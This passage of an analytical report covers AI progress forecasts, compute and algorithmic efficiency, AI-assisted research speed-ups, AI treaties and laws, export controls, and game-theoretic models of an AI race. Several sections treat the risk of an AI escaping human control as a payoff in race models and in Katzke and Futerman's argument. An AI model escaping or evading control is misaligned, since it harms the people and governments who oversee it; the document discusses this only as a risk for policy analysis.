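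Both sources of progress therefore depend on compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

The constant exists only if a given percentage increase in compute always has the same proportional effect on the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The researchers tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and also inferred time horizons from other benchmarks.

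A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, explaining 91% of the variation within the groups. That rose to 95% after Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. The line flattened somewhat at the high end. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families.

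They then asked what would happen if OpenAI's compute followed its own spending projections, which implied slower growth from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen after growth slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years later instead of two.

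Even on this model, little of the delay falls in 2027, because OpenAI projected that compute would still be growing fast that year. The model also assumed a steady trend, which has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures, reports that the time horizons of recent models double about every three and a half months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Worldwide chip sales, growing about 2.5-fold a year, did not speed up to match. A single company's research compute can grow faster than the world's chip sales, so this mismatch doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that something besides hardware was raising capability.

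### How much of the growth is hardware

Kaplan says that, at least at Anthropic, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The two factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and used it to estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If hardware also grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Hardware's share of that is

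ln 2.5 / (ln 2.5 + ln 6) = 0.92 / 2.71 = 34%

or about a third.

The sixfold figure is one of several estimates. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure leaves out the later stages of training.

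In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. But they think the new designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use far more compute without the training breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't show.

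The next table applies each estimate to two years in which hardware grows 6.25-fold, using the slope of 0.454 to convert effective compute into time horizon.

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Source | Effective compute after two years | Hardware's share of growth | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumed | 6.25 times | 100% | 2.3 times |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 22 times | 59% | 4.1 times |
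| 2.5-fold | Cunningham and colleagues | 41 times | 49% | 5.4 times |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 77 times | 42% | 7.2 times |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 225 times | 34% | 12 times |

The chips are the same in every row, but the final time horizons differ by a factor of five. The first row comes closest to a committed increase in capability, but even that increase requires companies to train new models on the chips. None of the rows comes near the recent pace, which would multiply the time horizon about a hundredfold in two years. Either algorithms have lately improved faster than any of these estimates, or a given gain in effective compute now lengthens the time horizon more than it did in the Llama and Qwen models.

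### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The third premise, that algorithms improve at a steady rate, has looked less safe since November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

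Chips improving on trend can't explain why the curve didn't flatten. Under a power law, multiplying compute by the same factor each year lowers the loss by a slightly smaller amount each time. OpenAI must have started using much more compute in pretraining, or better methods and data, or both.

One possibility is that AI had begun to speed up the research. A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. It applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using chips it had been unable to use before. If so, the steep fall is partly a catch-up and should slow once the backlog is gone. It would also mean that OpenAI's chips were a poor guide to its pretraining progress for two years, after which the progress came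 all at once.

The break in the loss curve may not mean an equally sharp break in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in two capability indices. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing a long answer, which a test of predicting text does not capture. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

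The pace of progress in capability has also changed. Epoch AI tested four measures and found that progress on three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among those models was two to three times as fast. The pace did not change on the fourth measure, which is based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Because developers choose what to train for, a forecast has to specify which capability it covers.

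Algorithmic progress could also slow down. Patel and Han note that if most of the gains have come from better data, progress could stall once developers run short of good text, unless AI-written text can replace it. They have no particular reason to expect this, but nobody has committed to preventing it.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues would object that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the number of experiments would too, and algorithms would improve more slowly.

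A related objection is that some methods work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who measured the gain after compute had grown 100,000-fold would credit the algorithm with an improvement that also depended on the extra compute.

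Davidson accepts the point but thinks the resulting error is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the one before, and that compute has grown only about threefold between the two. In his example, the measured gain is about threefold and would have been 2.5-fold with constant compute. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The reply to the broader objection is that researchers can get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model as a second input, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But AI systems now do some of this research, and their number and skill can grow much faster than a human staff can. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and research labor grows tenfold, the same formula gives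 a cut of only about 23%.

That formula assumes that labor can partly substitute for experiments. If every idea needs a large test that even clever researchers can't shrink, extra AI researchers will just wait for chips. The disagreement is largely about whether such substitution is possible, and outsiders have little data on it.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared was 9% per point. By that estimate, AI could not yet sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but they found that the gain per point was rising and did not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

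If chip sales stopped growing today, the world's stock of chips would grow about 2.8-fold over two years instead of 6.25-fold. Assuming research compute grows in proportion to the stock, the effect on effective compute depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If algorithms still improved sixfold a year, effective compute at the end of 2028 would be only three and a half months behind the trend. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would be more than ten months behind.

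The need for compute to run experiments probably limits algorithmic progress to some extent, or AI companies would not be competing so hard for chips. But this objection matters little for 2027, because the compute available for experiments will almost certainly grow that year. It matters more for 2028 and later, when growth in the chip supply depends on orders that buyers have not yet placed.

### Same chips, different forecasts

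The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how far expectations can move while the hardware outlook stays much the same. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put its arrival in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

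The biggest single reason for the change, which was not due to any new chip factory, was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

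They used several methods, which gave different dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
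| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Other forecasters have built similar models and got much later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a model with only eight parameters to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa's forecast is older and its milestone is slightly different, but a gap of about five years is far too large to attribute to chips.

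The evidence behind the November update is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

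Anthropic's faster progress may have another explanation. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case AI's help with research explains less of the change. A one-time gain of that kind would give little reason to expect a further acceleration in 2027.

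Even if the forecast is right, the outcome it predicts is not locked in. Lifland and colleagues make it conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they want companies to slow down. Their 2027 date therefore assumes that companies won't take the action most likely to make it wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay was too small to count as a substantial slowdown, but a long pause by all the leading companies would be one, and it would not require anyone to remove chips.

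But a slowdown would have to cover more than one input. Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of OpenAI's proposal, in which companies stop training models with a lower pretraining loss for at least a few months. They supported it but thought that further training might be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms during the pause, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and nearly return to the original trend.

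## Treaties and laws already signed

Governments could make a voluntary slowdown legally binding, and they have already adopted one treaty and several laws on AI. But a signed treaty or law may not affect any company for years, and governments can often change it in less time than it takes to build a data center.

### From signature to enforcement

A treaty commits a state in five stages. The first three follow the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and the last two depend on each country's own institutions.

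| Stage | What the state must do | How it can back out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, where ratification must follow | Avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose | Announce that it does not intend to join |
| Ratification | The same, until the treaty enters into force | Usually, withdraw the ratification before that date |
| Entry into force | Carry out the treaty in good faith | Use the exit clause, or get every other party to agree |
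| Domestic law | Give companies and officials specific duties | Amend or repeal the law, perhaps breaching the treaty |
| Enforcement | Investigate and penalize violations | Cut the regulator's budget or leave cases alone |

A signature alone is a weak commitment. The United States signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in 2000 but told the United Nations in 2002 that it did not intend to join. Ratification and entry into force can also take a long time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it.

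Once a treaty is in force, a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A state can usually leave, though, because most treaties have an exit clause and few of those clauses require a reason. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. Even then, it must give a year's notice. More states join a treaty that is easy to leave, but each has less reason to invest in complying, since the others might leave.

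Leaving a treaty can also take fewer people than joining one. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the United States can ratify it, but historical practice supports the president's power to withdraw alone, according to *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*.

### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. In most five-year periods, exits equaled 0.5 to 1.3% of all ratifications made up to then, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3% a year. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member.

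A later dataset, which runs to 2010, contains 74,255 ratifications and 572 unilateral exits, or one exit for every 130 ratifications. The two datasets cover different sets of treaties and probably define an exit differently. In many exits, a government is just dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a revised version, so a count that leaves these out will be much lower.

By either count, a state that has ratified a treaty will almost certainly still belong to it a year later. But these averages include many treaties that demand little of their members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their view of their defense needs. Countries might feel similar pressure to leave a treaty that limited their military or economic power, as proposals for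 an international halt to AI would.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 member states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first international AI treaty designed to be legally binding, but it doesn't bind anyone yet.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026, 20 months after signing it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101.

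The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts toward the five but not the three. Fifteen of the other signatories are member states and could supply those three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. To be in force by the end of 2027, it needs that ratification by August 31, 2027. That is possible, but at least four governments would have to ratify it within about ten months, and only one signatory did so in the first two years.

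Even in force, the convention would impose few direct obligations on private companies. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention excludes national defense, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. It would therefore have little effect on a company training a frontier model.

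The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. A draft decision published by EU Monitor describes the Act and other relevant EU law as the exclusive means of carrying out the treaty. The EU can amend the Act, and did so ten weeks after ratifying the treaty, so in practice its treaty commitment is no firmer than the Act.

A party can leave at any time by writing to the Council of Europe's secretary general. If a government gave notice on June 10, 2028, its obligations would end on October 1, less than four months later and far sooner than a large power transformer ordered the same day would arrive.

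### Which of the EU's dates held

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a timetable running to 2027. In July 2026 the EU changed part of it through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The table gives the dates for each main provision, mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of tasks, such as GPT or Claude.

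| Provision | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Held |
| Duty to make sure staff understand AI | February 2, 2025 | Held, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Appeared July 10, 2025 |
| Rules for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Held |
| Every member state names its regulators | August 2, 2025 | Many states were late |
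| European Commission can enforce the model rules | August 2, 2026 | Held |
| Generators mark their output as AI-made | August 2, 2026 | Held for new systems; December 2, 2026 for older ones |
| Each state has a supervised test program for new AI | August 2, 2026 | Now August 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | Now December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Now August 2, 2028 |
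| Model rules reach models sold before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged so far |

The dates for frontier models have held best. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, including the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

Most of the dates that slipped depended on work that others had to finish first. Companies could largely follow the bans just by reading them, but the high-risk rules rely on detailed technical standards, and the European standards bodies were late. Many governments had also not named the regulators who would supervise the rules. Legal deadlines, like data center opening dates, are more reliable when the work they depend on is on schedule.

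A legal duty can also change while its start date stays the same. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of understanding. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support staff in developing that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

The Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025, and they appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated them from a larger package to get them through before August 2. They became law nine days before that date, so a company that had prepared for the original high-risk deadline had read the law correctly but prepared for a deadline that never took effect.

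The Commission wanted to give existing generators until February 2027 to mark their output, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, but lawmakers shortened the deadline to December 2, 2026. They also added a ban, effective the same day, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The EU can change a law in less than eight months. In 2025 it postponed some of its corporate sustainability reporting rules in under seven weeks. But the Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to a change, so no single government or company can remove the model rules. Those rules have perhaps a 95% chance of still applying at the end of 2027. The high-risk rules are less certain to start on December 2, 2027, with a probability of perhaps 75%. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidance on them, and if the standards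 are still late, companies can repeat the argument for a delay that worked in 2026.

### A year of American export rules

American limits on chip exports have been even less stable, because the Commerce Department can change them without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. On May 13, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

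The rules for China changed direction even more often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits |
| July 2025 | It tells Nvidia that it will grant those licenses |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% cut |
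| January 2026 | The Commerce Department replaces its presumption against H200 licenses with case-by-case review |

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when the H20 restriction began, mostly for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use. Three months later it had permission to sell the chip again, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it.

The whole sequence, from the Diffusion Rule to the January 2026 H200 policy, took about a year, no longer than the wait for one of ASML's lithography machines. The Diffusion Rule never took full effect, so it would have been a poor basis for predicting where companies would put their chips in 2027. It was safer to predict that some limit would remain. The United States has restricted China's access to its most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and even the H200 policy left out Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

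Loosening an export rule can have more lasting effects than tightening one. If the United States allows chip sales to China for six months and then bans them, the chips already delivered will keep working, whereas after a six-month ban, buyers can still place their orders.

### State laws and attempts to override them

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but some states have. California's law, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

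California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold. Some of the law's requirements for individual models may therefore not apply to them, although a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has general duties. Better algorithms may have narrowed the law's reach within a year, without any repeal or postponement. The EU's comparable threshold is a tenth as high, so it should keep covering new models for longer.

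Opponents in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A Senate committee rewrote it to make compliance a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Opponents also tried and failed to put an override into the annual defense bill. The AI provisions in the version Congress passed that December instead covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

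A narrower attempt followed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. States could still have regulated chatbots, for example. But the draft could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

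In July the two representatives turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require independent audits and transparency reports. Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Every attempt to override the state laws has failed so far. They will probably still be in force at the end of 2027, but Congress could override them if its members reach agreement, and state legislatures could amend them.

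### Three proposals before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift.

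Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew, or the inputs it used to develop them, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

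Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The proposal is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the current Congress does not pass the bill by January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Congress then passed it in March 2027, the delayed parts would take effect in September 2028. Apart from the emergency powers, the Act is therefore very unlikely to restrict any company before the second half of 2028.

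The White House has acted faster. Its new task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim writes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach to releases. Officials can introduce or drop such policies within weeks, so the existence of these checks in December 2026 is weak evidence that they will exist in December 2028.

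### What remains when a law changes

Repealing a law may require only a vote or a signature, whereas canceling a half-built data center wastes concrete and equipment. But the offices, standards and habits that a law creates can outlast the law itself.

In both the United States and Europe, government AI offices have proved more durable than the policies they began with. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SAFE AI Act would now give it the power to limit the growth of AI capabilities. In Europe, the Omnibus postponed many of the AI Act's rules but expanded the powers of the Commission's AI Office.

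Rules in large markets may also persist because companies build their products around them. If maintaining two versions of a product costs more than making one that satisfies the strictest large market, a company will sell the stricter version everywhere. This is often called the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on companies elsewhere. The company may keep complying even after the rule is repealed, because it has already paid the setup costs. For example, it should keep a system for tracking safety incidents as long as the system is worth more to customers, insurers or its own engineers than it costs to run.

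This argument applies well to safety frameworks. A company can use the same document in every market, and the EU's code of practice and California's law both call for one. Several developers published theirs before any law required it. Even while the federal government opposed state regulation, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described signs of an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks. Most leading American developers will therefore very likely (perhaps 95%) still publish them at the end of 2027, whatever any one government does.

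It works less well when a company can easily treat one market differently. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from users in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, while releasing them elsewhere. A developer that sells access through its own servers can separate markets even more easily by checking where each customer is.

Whether a practice outlasts the law that required it also depends on how burdensome it is. Publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model, so a company gains little by stopping. Holding back a finished model for 60 days could make a company lose customers and its lead over rivals. If a government repealed a law requiring that wait, most companies would probably stop waiting at once, even if they kept their compliance staff and paperwork.

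## The argument that competition makes advanced AI inevitable

Companies and governments that propose to slow AI down usually meet the objection that their rivals would carry on without them. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Whoever builds more capable AI first gains a large advantage.
2. Several companies and countries can build it.
3. None of them can check that the others are holding back, or make them do so.
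4. So if one of them holds back, this changes only who builds advanced AI and when.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) would have "complete dominance" over those without it (Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). He thought the idea of an international safety treaty was "fanciful", according to the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. President Trump put the argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

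The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that humanity "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

Even if all four steps are right, it follows only that no single actor can prevent advanced AI. Advanced AI is inevitable only if the actors also can't stop together, and whether they can depends partly on how dangerous they think it is.

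### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds it, both get 0. A country that builds it first and keeps control of it gets 10, and its rival gets −10. If the AI escapes control, both get −90. If both countries build, each has an even chance of being first. (The numbers are invented, but the setup follows *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.)

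The first table gives the average results if both countries put the chance of losing control at 2%. Country A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −11.6, 8 |
| **A builds** | 8, −11.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building advanced AI, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had paused. The race argument is correct in that case unless something changes the payoffs.

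The results are different if both countries put the chance of losing control at 20%.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now each country does better by pausing if its rival pauses, though it should still build if its rival builds. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) retells Rousseau's story behind the name, in which hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

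The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the damage from losing control. Here W is 10 and D is 90, so the threshold is 10%. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%.

The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in that formula, but it affects how much trust a pause requires. With a 20% chance of losing control, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. With an 11% chance, just past the threshold, it would have to be 90% sure. Two governments could therefore both want a joint pause and still fail to get one because they don't trust each other enough.

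They could also disagree about the danger, but both will build even if only one of them thinks the risk is low. If A believes the 2% table and B believes the 20% table, A will build regardless of what B does. B, expecting this, will build as well, because building gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26.

Opinions about the danger of AI differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Trump, by contrast, presents winning as the whole problem in his slogan. The LessWrong post reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control, but the philosophy teacher who wrote it admits to not knowing what to make of that.

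### What the published models assume

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by scoring each country on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The score doesn't account for losing control of AI, so racing always scores higher.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes a shared loss from rushing and finds that either game is possible. If rushing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared loss is below 20% of the advantage of coming first.

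*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all race with little technical uncertainty, its formulas make a joint pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio exceeds about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races, because a careful country still has an 18% chance of finishing first.

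In both models, however, somebody eventually builds the AI even if both countries are careful. The models can therefore help explain whether countries will rush, but they can't show that anyone has to build it.

Jervis found a similar gap in a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

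Katzke and Futerman argue that the large advantage said to justify racing would also make racing dangerous. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and rivals might attack the project before it was finished. If the advantage is smaller or arrives gradually, other countries can keep up, and coming second is less frightening. Racing could still be rational, but only for a government that believes superintelligence will be both decisive and easy to control.

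### How many could build it

Because AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, a few governments could restrict the supply of new ones. They have much less control over published models. The best published model is only about three months behind the closed ones and runs on a couple of servers.

Running a model is much easier than building a better one, which still takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff. Few organizations have both, but the number will grow. If the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling by three-quarters a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $16 million in three years. A few governments could arrange a halt now, but a later one might need the cooperation of dozens.

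Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. An agreement between the United States and China might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a longer delay from the same six-month lead. In its illustrative model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so catching a leader that has stopped takes 12 months. One country's restraint can therefore slow its rivals too, which people who say "China would just do it" tend to overlook.

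### Could anyone check?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A month later Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that shows how governments might enforce a halt.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

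At the usual training efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so small hidden clusters would not be much use for training. The same 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, however, and are just enough to run a copy of Amazon's Ergo. The treaty could stop most large training runs without taking away the models people have already downloaded.

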